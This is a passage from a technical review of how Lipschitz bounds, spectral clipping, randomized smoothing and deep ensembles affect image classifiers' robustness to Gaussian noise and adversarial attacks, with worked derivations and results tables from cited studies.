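Clipping holds each layer's spectral norm at a chosen value $C$ during training, typically by lowering any singular value above $C$. A chain of $K$ clipped layers then has a Lipschitz constant of at most $C^K$. In deep networks, small changes in $C$ change this bound greatly. With 20 layers, it is 38 for $C = 1.2$, 1 for $C = 1$ and 0.01 for $C = 0.8$.

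A related method, spectral normalization, divides the whole weight matrix by its spectral norm, which scales all its singular values by the same factor. To find the spectral norm, programs often use the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in bounds, that this method approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early gives an estimate of $L$ that is too low and a guarantee that is too strong.

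Clipping caps the largest singular value but allows the others to shrink, so useful differences between pictures can fade from layer to layer. Orthogonal layers avoid this. All their singular values equal 1, which means that $W^{\top}W = I$ for a square matrix and that the layer preserves the length of every input change. There are three main ways to obtain such layers:

- A penalty proportional to $\|W^{\top}W-I\|_F^2$ pulls the weights toward orthogonality during training, but they usually only come close to it.
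- A formula can turn any matrix $\theta$ into an orthogonal one. For example, the matrix exponential of $\theta-\theta^{\top}$ is always orthogonal, so training can adjust $\theta$ freely.
- The training algorithm can start from orthogonal weights and take only steps that keep them orthogonal.

### Parts of a network that escape the bound

Many networks contain batch normalization, which can defeat clipping entirely. For each channel, it subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the values $z$ and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$:

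$$y = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $v$ is the variance and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At test time, $\mu$ and $v$ are fixed numbers saved from training, so the step multiplies every change in $z$ by $\gamma/\sqrt{v+\epsilon}$. If the channel has a standard deviation of 0.1 and $\gamma = 1$, the factor is about 10.

This factor also tends to undo any clipping. If clipping makes a layer's outputs ten times smaller, their standard deviation also becomes ten times smaller, and batch normalization scales them back up, so the network computes almost the same function as before. In *Orthogonium*, a software library of Lipschitz-bounded layers, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) write that batch normalization "destroys Lipschitz control". Their replacement subtracts the mean without rescaling.

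Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, also raise the bound. A block whose layers have a constant of 1 can have a constant of 2, and ten such blocks in a row can reach 1,024. *Orthogonium* offers a weighted average of input and output instead, which keeps the constant at 1. Standard attention, the step by which transformers exchange information between patches, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks, so clipping is mainly a tool for convolutional and fully connected networks.

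### What the certificate covers

A known Lipschitz constant turns a picture's margin into a certificate, a distance within which no perturbation can change the label. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the list of scores by a length of at most $L\|\delta\|$. The gap between two scores shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount $a$. The list then changes by a length of $\sqrt2\,a$ and the gap by $2a$, which is $\sqrt2$ times as much. The label therefore stays the same as long as

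$$\|\delta\| < \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

A large margin does not help much if $L$ is also large. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 picture on which an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero at a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same picture. A low $L$ is not enough either. Dividing all scores by ten divides both the margin and $L$ by ten without changing any labels. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, point out that the function with the lowest possible $L$ is useless because it gives every picture the same scores.

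For $L = 1$ and a margin of 1, the certified radius is 0.71. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$ has a typical length of 5.54 on a CIFAR-10 image, almost eight times the certified radius. The certificate covers typical noise only up to $\sigma \approx 0.013$, or about three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. On a 224 × 224 image, the limit is less than half a step.

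Noise outside the certified radius can be harmless. If the decision boundary were flat and 0.71 away from the input, noise at $\sigma = 0.1$ would cause an error in fewer than one in a trillion noisy copies. The certificate must hold for the worst perturbation of a given length, and random noise almost never comes close to that worst case.

### How much the scores fluctuate

The Gaussian concentration inequality gives a more useful guarantee for noise. Suppose a function $g$ has a single output and a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$. When its input carries Gaussian noise, the probability that $g$ falls at least $t$ below its average is at most $\exp(-t^2/2K^2\sigma^2)$. The gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score changes by at most $\sqrt2\,L$ per unit of length, so $K = \sqrt2\,L$. If $M(x+\delta)$ is this gap on a noisy copy, then

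$$\mathbb{P}\big[M(x+\delta) \le \mathbb{E}\,M(x+\delta) - t\big] \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{4L^2\sigma^2}\right).$$

If $L = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and the gap averages $t = 0.5$ over the noisy copies of a picture, at most about 0.2% of the copies are misclassified. This bound is somewhat loose, since the exact figure for a linear classifier with the same $K$ would be 0.02%. Doubling either $L$ or $\sigma$ raises the bound to 21%.

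This bound does not depend on the number of pixels. At $\sigma = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, a worst-case perturbation as long as the noise could lower the gap by 7.8, but the standard deviation of the gap under noise is at most $\sqrt2\,L\sigma = 0.14$. The ratio between the two is $\sqrt d$, or about 55. The same factor separates random from worst-case perturbations at a flat boundary, but here the boundary can have any shape.

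### The average can still move

The inequality limits how far the gap strays from its average under noise, but not how far that average lies from the gap on the clean picture. Suppose the gap is 1 on a clean CIFAR-10 picture and falls by 1 for each unit of distance in every direction, which is well within the limit for $L = 1$. At $\sigma = 0.1$, nearly all noisy copies lie about 5.5 from the clean picture, so the gap on them is about −4.5. The network therefore misclassifies nearly all the noisy copies, even though the gap barely fluctuates.

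That example is artificial, but ReLU produces a similar shift in ordinary networks, as it did for the edge filter in a smooth patch of sky. Suppose a layer outputs 3,072 values that would be zero without noise, and each has independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. After ReLU, the next layer adds them with equal weights of $1/\sqrt{3072}$, so its spectral norm is 1, and both layers satisfy a clipping value of 1. The sum still rises by 2.2 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.06. If this sum raises the score of a wrong class, it can overcome a margin of 1 on nearly every noisy copy.

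For a smooth function and small noise, the shift is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,M(x+\delta) - M(x) \;\approx\; \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 M(x),$$

where the trace adds up the curvature of $M$ over all input directions. A Lipschitz bound limits slopes, not curvature, and slight curvatures in thousands of directions can add up to a large shift. A linear classifier has no curvature, so its average gap under noise equals its clean gap. For a neural network, the average has to be measured on noisy copies.

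### Average and worst-case amplification

Clipping also leaves open how much noise travels through the inside of the network. For a linear layer $W$, the squared length of the noise in the output averages

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W\delta\|^2 = \sigma^2\|W\|_F^2 = \sigma^2\,(s_1^2+s_2^2+\dots),$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The typical length of the output noise is therefore $\sigma\|W\|_F$ and depends on all the singular values. The worst-case perturbation of length $r$ grows to $r\,s_1$, which depends only on the largest.

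The two can rank layers in opposite orders. The table compares two layers with 100 inputs and 100 outputs. Layer A has one singular value of 3 and 99 of 0.1. Layer B is orthogonal, so all its singular values are 1. The incoming perturbation has length 1 in both cases, which for random noise means $\sigma = 0.1$.

| Layer | Output length, worst case | Output length, random noise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.32 |
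| A, clipped at 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| B | 1 | 1 |

Layer A is three times as sensitive as B to a worst-case perturbation, but it lets through only a third as much random noise. Clipping at 1 changes only A. Clipping at $C$ keeps the spectral norm to at most $C$, but it limits the Frobenius norm only loosely, to at most $C\sqrt{r}$ for a layer with $r$ nonzero singular values. For a given spectral norm, orthogonal layers have the largest possible Frobenius norm and pass on the most noise. They also pass on more of the image, so they are not necessarily worse. The effect on the prediction depends on how large the noise in the scores is relative to the gaps between them.

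Weight decay, an older technique that penalizes the sum of the squared weights, acts directly on the Frobenius norm of a fully connected layer.

A linear classifier computes a single score gap with one row of weights $u$. A matrix with one row has only one nonzero singular value, so both norms equal $\|u\|$. A Lipschitz bound therefore limits the fluctuation of the final gap, even though it gives little information about the amount of noise inside the network. That internal noise matters because ReLU can turn it into a shift of the average.

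### Training with noise as a penalty on slopes

Gaussian augmentation also makes a network less sensitive, without an explicit bound. When the noise is small, we can approximate the loss on a noisy copy by the loss $\ell$ on the clean picture plus a slope term and a curvature term. The noise is as likely to point up the slope as down it, so the slope term averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(x+\delta) \;\approx\; \ell(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2\ell(x).$$

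For a network with one output $f$, a target $y$ and the squared loss $\ell = \tfrac12(f-y)^2$, the trace of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input is $\|\nabla f\|^2 + (f-y)\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 f$. Once the network fits its training data well, $f-y$ is close to zero and the second term nearly vanishes. Training with noise then approximately minimizes the ordinary loss plus $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\|\nabla f\|^2$, which penalizes steep slopes. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the weight of the penalty is 0.005. With several outputs, the penalty uses the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, so training with noise reduces the average response to noise, which clipping leaves largely unconstrained.

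In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017), Liu, Cheng and colleagues use the same expansion to argue that training with noise is equivalent to penalizing the Lipschitz constant. Their argument assumes that the loss is a convex function of the noise, which is generally untrue for neural networks. The penalty also acts only near the training images, while a Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. The expansion holds only for small noise, so it can't fully explain Rusak and colleagues' results with a noise level of 0.5.

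Liu and colleagues add noise inside the network as well, before every convolution. When they added it at test time to a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, accuracy on clean images fell to about 20%. Adding the noise during training too, and averaging several noisy passes at test time, restored most of the accuracy.

Some methods use noise to estimate the Lipschitz constant. Khan and colleagues make one noisy copy of each training picture and add a penalty if the network's output changes by more than $L$ times the length of the noise. This takes much less computation than adversarial training, but random noise usually misses the direction in which the network is most sensitive. For example, suppose a linear map with 3,072 inputs stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and sends all the others to zero. It would stretch typical noise by a factor of only about $10/\sqrt{3072} = 0.18$,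 so a penalty with $L = 1$ would almost never apply, although the true constant is 10. The method limits the average stretch and only encourages a low Lipschitz constant, so Khan and colleagues describe the robustness they measured as empirical, not certified.

### Experiments on noisy pictures

In an early test of a similar penalty, *Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity* (Usama and Chang, 2018) trained small networks on three datasets and tested them under Gaussian noise. The table shows the results for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with the same limit and penalty weight throughout. Usama and Chang used the training noise only to compute the penalty.

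| Training | Clean | Test noise 0.3 | Test noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8% | 38.3% | 18.0% |
| Penalty, training noise 0.05 | 93.0% | 42.1% | 21.6% |
| Penalty, training noise 0.25 | 89.0% | 57.9% | 25.8% |
| Penalty, training noise 0.5 | 84.6% | 72.4% | 45.5% |

The gains under noise are large, but so is the loss of clean accuracy at the strongest setting. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, one version of the penalty raised accuracy at noise level 0.3 from 50.7% to 68.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 80.4% to 78.9%. On handwritten digits from MNIST, the best setting raised accuracy under very strong noise from 65% to 78% without lowering accuracy on clean digits.

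It is doubtful that the Lipschitz limit produced these gains. The penalty trains the network to give similar outputs for clean and noisy copies, which is similar to training on noisy data, and Usama and Chang did not compare the penalty with ordinary Gaussian augmentation. Their theory also predicts that a stricter limit helps, but with training noise of 0.25, a limit ten times looser gave higher accuracy at test noise 0.3 in four of six comparisons on CIFAR-10.

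Two later experiments controlled a true upper bound on $L$ without training on noisy images, so they are better tests of the bound itself. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on MNIST, alternating between ordinary training steps and a semidefinite program that lowers the bound. In 2025, ul Abdeen and colleagues repeated the comparison and added Lip-Loop, a method that rewrites the constraint so that the program can adjust more of its variables at once.

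| Training | Clean accuracy, 2020 | Bound on $L$, 2020 | Clean accuracy, 2025 | Bound on $L$, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 96.5% | 140.6 |
| Weight decay | 90.58% | 9.5 | 90.4% | 15.3 |
| Method of 2020 | 96.45% | 8.7 | 96.3% | 13.2 |
| Lip-Loop | – | – | 97.1% | 9.8 |

Both groups then added Gaussian noise to the test digits. In the 2020 study, the Lipschitz-trained network had an advantage mainly when the noise was weak, as it did with uniform noise. In the 2025 study, Lip-Loop had the highest accuracy across the noise levels tested, averaged over ten trials. The network with weight decay lost accuracy more gradually as the noise increased, but its accuracy was much lower to begin with.

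These results are consistent with the concentration inequality. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a Lipschitz bound of 9.8 limits the standard deviation of the score gap to 1.4, while a bound of 140.6 allows up to 20. The actual fluctuations may be much smaller in both networks. The results for weight decay show again that a low bound is not enough if the network fits the data poorly.

The evidence is still limited. MNIST digits are simple, the networks were small, and neither group tested a network trained on noisy images, which is the obvious alternative and requires little extra computation. In 2020, training with the Lipschitz method took 2,566 seconds, compared with 56 seconds for ordinary training.

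Other recent work on Lipschitz control measured robustness to attacks instead. Khan and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet. On MNIST, their best network kept about 53% accuracy under a PGD attack that reduced the unconstrained networks' accuracy to almost zero. Such results can't replace tests on noise, because a method can reduce the worst-case response without reducing the average one.

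### The cost in clean accuracy

A strict bound usually lowers clean accuracy, since the network can no longer change its scores quickly between similar pictures of different classes. How much accuracy drops depends on how the bound is enforced. In *LipKernel*, Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared several constructions on MNIST, where an unconstrained convolutional network reached 99.0% clean accuracy. The next table gives the clean accuracy of networks with the same layout and a guaranteed bound.

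| Bound on $L$ | Orthogonal layers | LipKernel | Sandwich layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.3% |

At a bound of 4, the loss of accuracy had almost disappeared. Orthogonal layers lost the most accuracy because they fix every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1. LipKernel and Sandwich layers constrain neighboring layers jointly, so they permit a wider range of networks under the same overall bound. Accuracy also depended on the network's layout. With average pooling, which merges neighboring values, LipKernel reached only 91.7% at a bound of 1, compared with 99.3% without a constraint.

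Ordinary training often produces a far higher Lipschitz bound than the task requires. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) reports a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with a bound of 15.2 that matched the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with a bound of 7,618.8. Both reached only 45% accuracy, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much accuracy better networks would lose under a low bound.

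In principle, a low bound need not reduce accuracy if images of different classes are far enough apart. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same constant. Finding such a network from limited data is harder. They also report that doubling the training data for CIFAR-10 raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Training losses that require larger margins improve certified accuracy at large distances but reduce clean accuracy.

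### Noise and attacks in the 2026 reviews

Brau and colleagues describe attacks as the worst case of noisy inputs. Citing Fawzi and colleagues, they note that such perturbations are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. The rest of their tutorial concerns the worst case and measures success by certified accuracy, the share of images that a network both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Luo and colleagues take a broader view, citing studies of both attacks and common corruptions as evidence that sensitivity to input changes matters. Robustness to attacks and robustness to noise need separate measurements because, as the spectral and Frobenius norms show, one layer can be better than another against attacks but worse against noise.

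Both effects come together in randomized smoothing, which Brau and colleagues show to be a form of Lipschitz control. Here the classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most frequent label. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of copies that receive the most and second most frequent labels. No perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

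can change the result of the vote, whatever network produces the individual labels. With shares of 99% and 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, the radius is 0.23, exactly the distance to a flat boundary with an error rate of 1%. High accuracy in noise therefore yields a guarantee against attacks, but only for the vote and not for a single pass through the network. The vote also requires many passes for each picture, and because it estimates the shares from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

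## How an ensemble cancels errors caused by noise

Randomized smoothing uses one network to label many noisy copies of a picture, whereas an ensemble uses several networks to label one noisy picture, such as a photo taken in bad light. Every member of the ensemble therefore receives the same noise. Combining the members can cancel only the part of the noise's effect that differs between them, so it changes nothing if they all respond to the noise in the same way.

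Averaging ten photographs of one scene reduces the noise, because each photograph has its own. An ensemble can't reduce the noise in its input, however many networks it has, because they all receive the same photograph.

### Averaging and voting

An ensemble can average its members' outputs and choose the class with the highest average, or it can let each member cast one vote. The two rules sometimes disagree. Suppose that, on a noisy panda picture, one of three members scores "panda" 2 points above "indri", while the other two each score "indri" 0.5 points above "panda". The average gap is 0.33 in favor of "panda", but "indri" wins the vote. Averaging takes the size of each gap into account, so one member with a large gap can outweigh the others, whether or not it is right.

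An ensemble can average its members' raw scores or the probabilities computed from those scores. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2023) describes averaging probabilities as the most common choice for deep ensembles, which usually consist of networks with the same design and different random starting weights. Averaging scores is easier to analyze because the ensemble's score gap between two classes is then the average of its members' gaps.

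### Average error minus diversity

For squared loss, an exact formula links an ensemble's error to its diversity. Krogh and Vedelsby proved it in 1994. If $k$ members predict the numbers $q_1,\dots,q_k$, their average is $\bar q$ and the correct value is $y$, then

$$(\bar q-y)^2 = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k (q_i-y)^2 \;-\; \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k (q_i-\bar q)^2.$$

The left side is the ensemble's error. The right side is the average error of the members minus their diversity, which here means the spread of their predictions around the average prediction. Because the spread can't be negative, the ensemble's error is never larger than the average error of its members.

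For example, suppose the correct value is 1 and three members predict 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3. Their average squared error is 0.117 and their diversity is 0.107, so the ensemble's squared error is 0.01. Now suppose noise lowers all three predictions by 0.4. Averaging doesn't reduce this shift because it is the same for every member. The diversity is still 0.107, but the average squared error rises to 0.357 and the ensemble's to 0.25.

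*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu et al., 2023) extends the formula to other losses. The formula holds for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, if the ensemble averages its members' scores. Diversity is then the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far each member's probabilities are from the ensemble's. If the ensemble averages probabilities instead, its loss is still no higher than its members' average loss, but the size of the reduction depends on which class is correct.

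The formula fails for the 0-1 loss, which counts only whether the predicted label is right or wrong. Suppose three members split two to one between two classes. If the majority is right, voting lowers the error from the members' average of 1/3 to 0. If the majority is wrong, voting raises it from 2/3 to 1, even though the members disagree just as much. Wood and colleagues prove that, for this loss, no measure of diversity that ignores the correct labels can give diversity's effect on the ensemble's error, whatever rule combines the members.

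They also argue against maximizing diversity, because changes that increase it can make the members worse. In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, an ensemble of networks with 20 hidden units each was much more diverse than an ensemble of networks with 100 each, but its loss was higher because its members were weaker.

### Three members voting

How much a vote helps depends on how the members' errors coincide. Suppose each of three members misclassifies 10% of noisy pictures. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two err together is

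$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%.$$

The table compares this with other patterns of error. In every pattern, each member has an error rate of 10%, and members that err on the same picture choose the same wrong class.

| How the errors coincide | Error rate of the vote |
|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% |
| Independently, but at a rate of 2% on half the pictures and 18% on the rest | 4.3% |
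| All three err together on 5% of pictures, otherwise independently | 5.8% |
| Always together | 10% |
| Always in pairs, with the third member right | 15% |

The 4.3% case shows that members' errors can be correlated even if the members share only the pictures. Noise hides more of the important detail in some pictures than in others, and all members tend to do badly on the pictures where it hides more.

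If five members each misclassify 10% of pictures and their errors are independent, their majority vote misclassifies only 0.9%, and this rate approaches zero as the ensemble grows. This result is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. But if all members err together on 5% of pictures, the vote's error rate can't fall below 5%, however many members are added.

*Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (Bax, 2021) gives the case with errors in pairs. Each of the three possible pairs of members errs on a different 5% of the pictures, so each member errs on 10% and the vote errs on 15%. For an odd number $m$ of members with an average error rate $p$ below one half, the vote's highest possible error rate is $2p\,(1-\tfrac{1}{m+1})$, which approaches twice the members' average as $m$ grows. Bax also shows that extra voters help on pictures that fewer than half of the members get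 wrong, and hurt on pictures that more than half get wrong. For example, if 51 of 101 members get a picture wrong, a member picked at random is wrong about half the time, but the full vote is always wrong.

Such bad cases seem to be rare in practice. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, give a condition that excludes them. Let $W$ be the share of members that misclassify a randomly chosen picture. The ensemble is "competent" if, for every $t$ from 0 to ½,

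$$\mathbb{P}\big[t \le W < \tfrac12\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{P}\big[\tfrac12 \le W \le 1-t\big].$$

An ensemble is competent, roughly, if narrow wrong majorities are no more common than equally narrow correct ones. A competent ensemble's vote is wrong no more often than its members are on average. This condition held on every task that Theisen and colleagues tested, including CIFAR-10.

Under heavy noise, however, an ensemble can fail this condition. At $t=0$, the condition requires most members to be right on at least half of the pictures, which is impossible if their average accuracy is below 25%. The ImageNet models that Zhang, Prasse and colleagues tested fell far below 25% accuracy under the heaviest Gaussian noise, so the guarantee would not apply to an ensemble of such models. Voting might still help, because the wrong members may split their votes among the 1,000 classes and let a correct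 minority win.

Theisen and colleagues also bound the improvement. They divide the rate at which two randomly drawn members disagree by the average error rate. In a competent ensemble, the share of errors that voting removes is at most this ratio. If members misclassify 40% of noisy pictures on average but two members disagree on only 20%, voting removes at most half of the errors. They also give a lower bound, but with ten classes it guarantees an improvement only if the ratio exceeds 1.44. For networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly, the ratio was typically below 1, and ensembles of them improved less.

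The ratio of disagreement to error matters because noise usually increases both. If the members' error rate rises faster than their disagreement, voting may reduce the error by a smaller fraction than it does on clean pictures, even though the members disagree more often.

### Noise in linear members

We can calculate how much of the noise cancels for linear classifiers. In an example with two classes, member $i$ computes the gap between their scores with weights $w_i = s + r_i$. All members share the vector $s$, which has length 0.6. Each member also has its own vector $r_i$, which has length 0.8 and is perpendicular to $s$ and to every other member's $r_j$. Each member's weight vector therefore has length $\sqrt{0.36+0.64}=1$.

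Suppose every member has a margin of 1 on a clean picture, and the picture then receives Gaussian noise with $\sigma=1$. Each member's boundary is then at distance $\sigma$, so a single member errs with probability $\Phi(-1)=15.9\%$. When $k$ members average their scores, the ensemble's weights are $s+\frac1k\sum_i r_i$. The shared parts add up in full, but the private parts point in different directions and partly cancel:

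$$\|\bar w\| = \sqrt{0.36+\frac{0.64}{k}}.$$

The average margin is still 1, so the error probability is $\Phi(-1/\|\bar w\|)$ and the distance to the decision boundary is $1/\|\bar w\|$.

| Members | Length of the ensemble's weights | Distance to the boundary | Error rate in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.21 | 11.3% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.32 | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.43 | 7.6% |
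| 10 | 0.65 | 1.54 | 6.2% |
| Limit | 0.60 | 1.67 | 4.8% |

The remaining 4.8% comes entirely from the shared part. A majority vote approaches the same limit more slowly. With three members, its error rate is 10.7%, but it would be 6.8% if their errors were independent.

In this example, diversity helps against both noise and attacks. The distance to the boundary and the noise level that the ensemble can tolerate at a given error rate both grow by the factor $1/\|\bar w\|$. Since $\|\bar w\|$ is also the Lipschitz constant of the score gap, averaging lowers that constant without lowering the margin.

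The benefit depends on every member keeping its margin, and making members more diverse may reduce that margin. Suppose three ordinary members have a shared part of length 0.8 and private parts of length 0.6. Their average weights have length 0.87, compared with 0.76 for the members in the table, whose shared part has length 0.6. Training that reduced the shared part from 0.8 to 0.6 would therefore help only if the members kept at least 87% of their margin. This could be hard if the members have to rely on different features of the picture, since some features are less informative than others.

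### The same calculation for trained networks

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, derive a more general version of the formula for networks that average their scores. Let $\zeta$ be the correlation between two members' responses to the same noise. Averaging $k$ members multiplies the variance that noise causes in the score gap by

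$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k},$$

which approaches $\zeta$ as $k$ grows. The linear example is the case $\zeta=0.36$. Whatever the value of $\zeta$, three members achieve two thirds of the possible reduction in variance and five achieve 80%. This fits the experiments by Horváth and colleagues, in which three to five members gave most of the improvement.

One test of the assumptions behind the formula used 50 small ResNet-20 networks, trained on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures with different random seeds. The networks then processed 1,000 noisy copies of each of 100 pictures. At a noise level of 0.25, the model behind the formula described their responses very well. The noise shifted the average response very little, as it would for a linear network. At a level of 1.0, the average shift varied much more between pictures, and the linear approximation began to fail.

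For one picture in the experiments, going from one network to 50 raised the expected certified radius of randomized smoothing by 191%, while giving a single network 50 times as many noisy copies raised it by only 28%. Adding networks helps more because it makes the right answer more frequent, whereas extra copies only give a more precise estimate of how often the single network is right.

### Where noise and attacks come apart

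Real networks may not get the equal benefit seen in the linear example, because noise can also shift their average score gap, and members with the same design may shift in the same direction. Suppose noise lowers the average gap from 1 to 0.5 in every member of the linear example, with the same fluctuations as before. A single member then errs on 30.9% of noisy copies, an ensemble of three on 25.5%, and a very large ensemble on 20.2%. Averaging still helps, but much less than it did without the shift. The shift builds up over the long distance that noise moves a picture, so it may have little effect on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which lies close to the clean picture.

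An attacker who can see the whole ensemble has another advantage over random noise. If the members are linear, the attacker can move the picture directly against their average weights. If they are nonlinear, their gradients vary with the input, so the parts that the members don't share may be perpendicular at the clean picture but line up somewhere nearby. An attack such as PGD can search for such a place, while random noise rarely lands in a small region where most members err. An ensemble may therefore make far fewer errors in noise even though the nearest adversarial example stays about as close as before.

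Diversity looks much more effective if the attacker can see only one member. In the linear example, moving a distance of 1 against the weights of member 1 brings that member to its boundary but lowers another member's gap by only $w_1\cdot w_2 = 0.36$. The attacker would have to move 2.78 in the same direction to fool the other member, and 1.74 to fool an average of three. An attacker who sees all three has to move only 1.32. Tests that transfer attacks from one member to another therefore measure how much the members share, but overstate the protection against an attacker with full access.

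Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study a defense that uses this gap. The defender has many different models of nearly equal accuracy. After detecting an attack on one, the defender switches to another that the attack does not fool. They demonstrate the idea mainly with decision trees and linear models. The defense relies on the attack being built for the replaced model, so it doesn't establish that an average of the same models would resist an attacker who sees them all. Switching to an equally accurate model gives no general advantage against random noise, because the noise isn't aimed at any particular model.

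### How rewarding diversity can fail

If differences between members help, training could reward them, for example by subtracting a multiple of the diversity from the loss. Abe and colleagues tested four such rewards on 574 ensembles of three or four networks. They also reversed the rewards to make members more alike.

Rewarding diversity improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of the 134 ensembles of large networks worse and did not significantly change another 29%. For an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% without a reward to 71.1% with a moderate reward and 70.2% with a strong one. Discouraging diversity did little harm to large networks. In that test, 74% of the ensembles performed about as well as before or better.

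Abe and colleagues attribute this to the reward for diversity also acting on predictions that were already right. Large networks label most pictures correctly and give the correct class a probability close to 1. If one member lowers this probability, no other can rise above 1 to compensate, so the ensemble becomes less certain and may change its label. Ensembles that predict numbers with no upper or lower limit don't have this problem, because one member can overshoot while another undershoots. When they tested large networks on such tasks, rewarding diversity could help.

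Noise makes networks less accurate and less confident, so differences between an ensemble's members can help more on noisy pictures. But if the training pictures are clean, the reward for diversity acts mostly on pictures that a large network already labels correctly. It would help with noise only if the differences it creates on clean pictures also make the members' responses to noise less correlated.

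Training all members together to minimize the ensemble's own loss has a related problem. Since the ensemble's loss equals the average member loss minus diversity, this joint training already includes a reward for diversity. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, compared it with training each member separately. They used the loss

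$$\text{average member loss} \;-\; \beta\times\text{diversity},$$

where $\beta=0$ means separate training and $\beta=1$ means joint training.

On ImageNet, joint training performed worse than separate training for all eight network designs tested. An ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy when the networks were trained separately and 62.7% when they were trained jointly. For an ensemble of three DenseNets, the figures were 70.6% and 60.8%.

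The cause is what Jeffares and colleagues call learner collusion, in which members shift their outputs in opposite directions and so look diverse without changing their average. Suppose two members both predict the correct number, and training then moves one up by $c$ and the other down by $c$. With squared loss, the average member error and the diversity both rise from zero to $c^2$, so the training loss rises by $(1-\beta)c^2$. This increase is $c^2$ in separate training ($\beta = 0$) and zero in joint training ($\beta = 1$). With $\beta$ above 1, training could lower the loss without limit by moving the members farther apart.

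Jeffares and colleagues looked for this effect in four regression tasks with tabular data. As $\beta$ approached 1, diversity rose sharply, often far above the ensemble's error. Subtracting a constant offset from each member's predictions, which left the ensemble's predictions unchanged, typically removed about half of the diversity at $\beta=1$. Removing some members at random increased the error much more in jointly trained ensembles than in separately trained ones, because the remaining members no longer balanced one another. In classification of CIFAR images, jointly trained ensembles generalized less well, with a larger gap between training and test loss.

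Averaging members that differ only by a constant offset does not reduce the error caused by noise. If one member computes $w\cdot x+5$ and another $w\cdot x-5$, their diversity under squared loss is 25, but noise changes both outputs by the same amount. Their responses to noise have a correlation of $\zeta=1$, so averaging cancels none of it. To check whether members differ in a useful way, researchers can give them the same noisy copies of an input and measure how strongly the changes in their score gaps correlate, as Horváth and colleagues did. *LOTOS* trains corresponding layers of different members to respond to different directions, to reduce such overlap inside the networks.

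## What ensembles gain on corrupted images

An ensemble of independently trained networks is usually a few percentage points more accurate on corrupted images than a single member. Researchers broadly agree on this but disagree about whether adding diversity would make an ensemble more robust. They disagree partly because studies use different baselines. Some compare an ensemble that was rewarded for diversity with one that wasn't, while others compare an ensemble with a single larger network.

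### The gain over one member

Sakai, Tsuge and Hasegawa (2025), in *Noisy Deep Ensemble*, compared a single ResNet-18 with the average of ten on CIFAR-10-C. The ten differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. In the table, severity 0 means clean images, and the last column shows a kind of ensemble that takes less compute because its members are all derived from one trained network.

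| Severity | One network | Ten separate networks | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Ten networks from one parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.65% | 91.58% | 1.9 | 19% | 91.32% |
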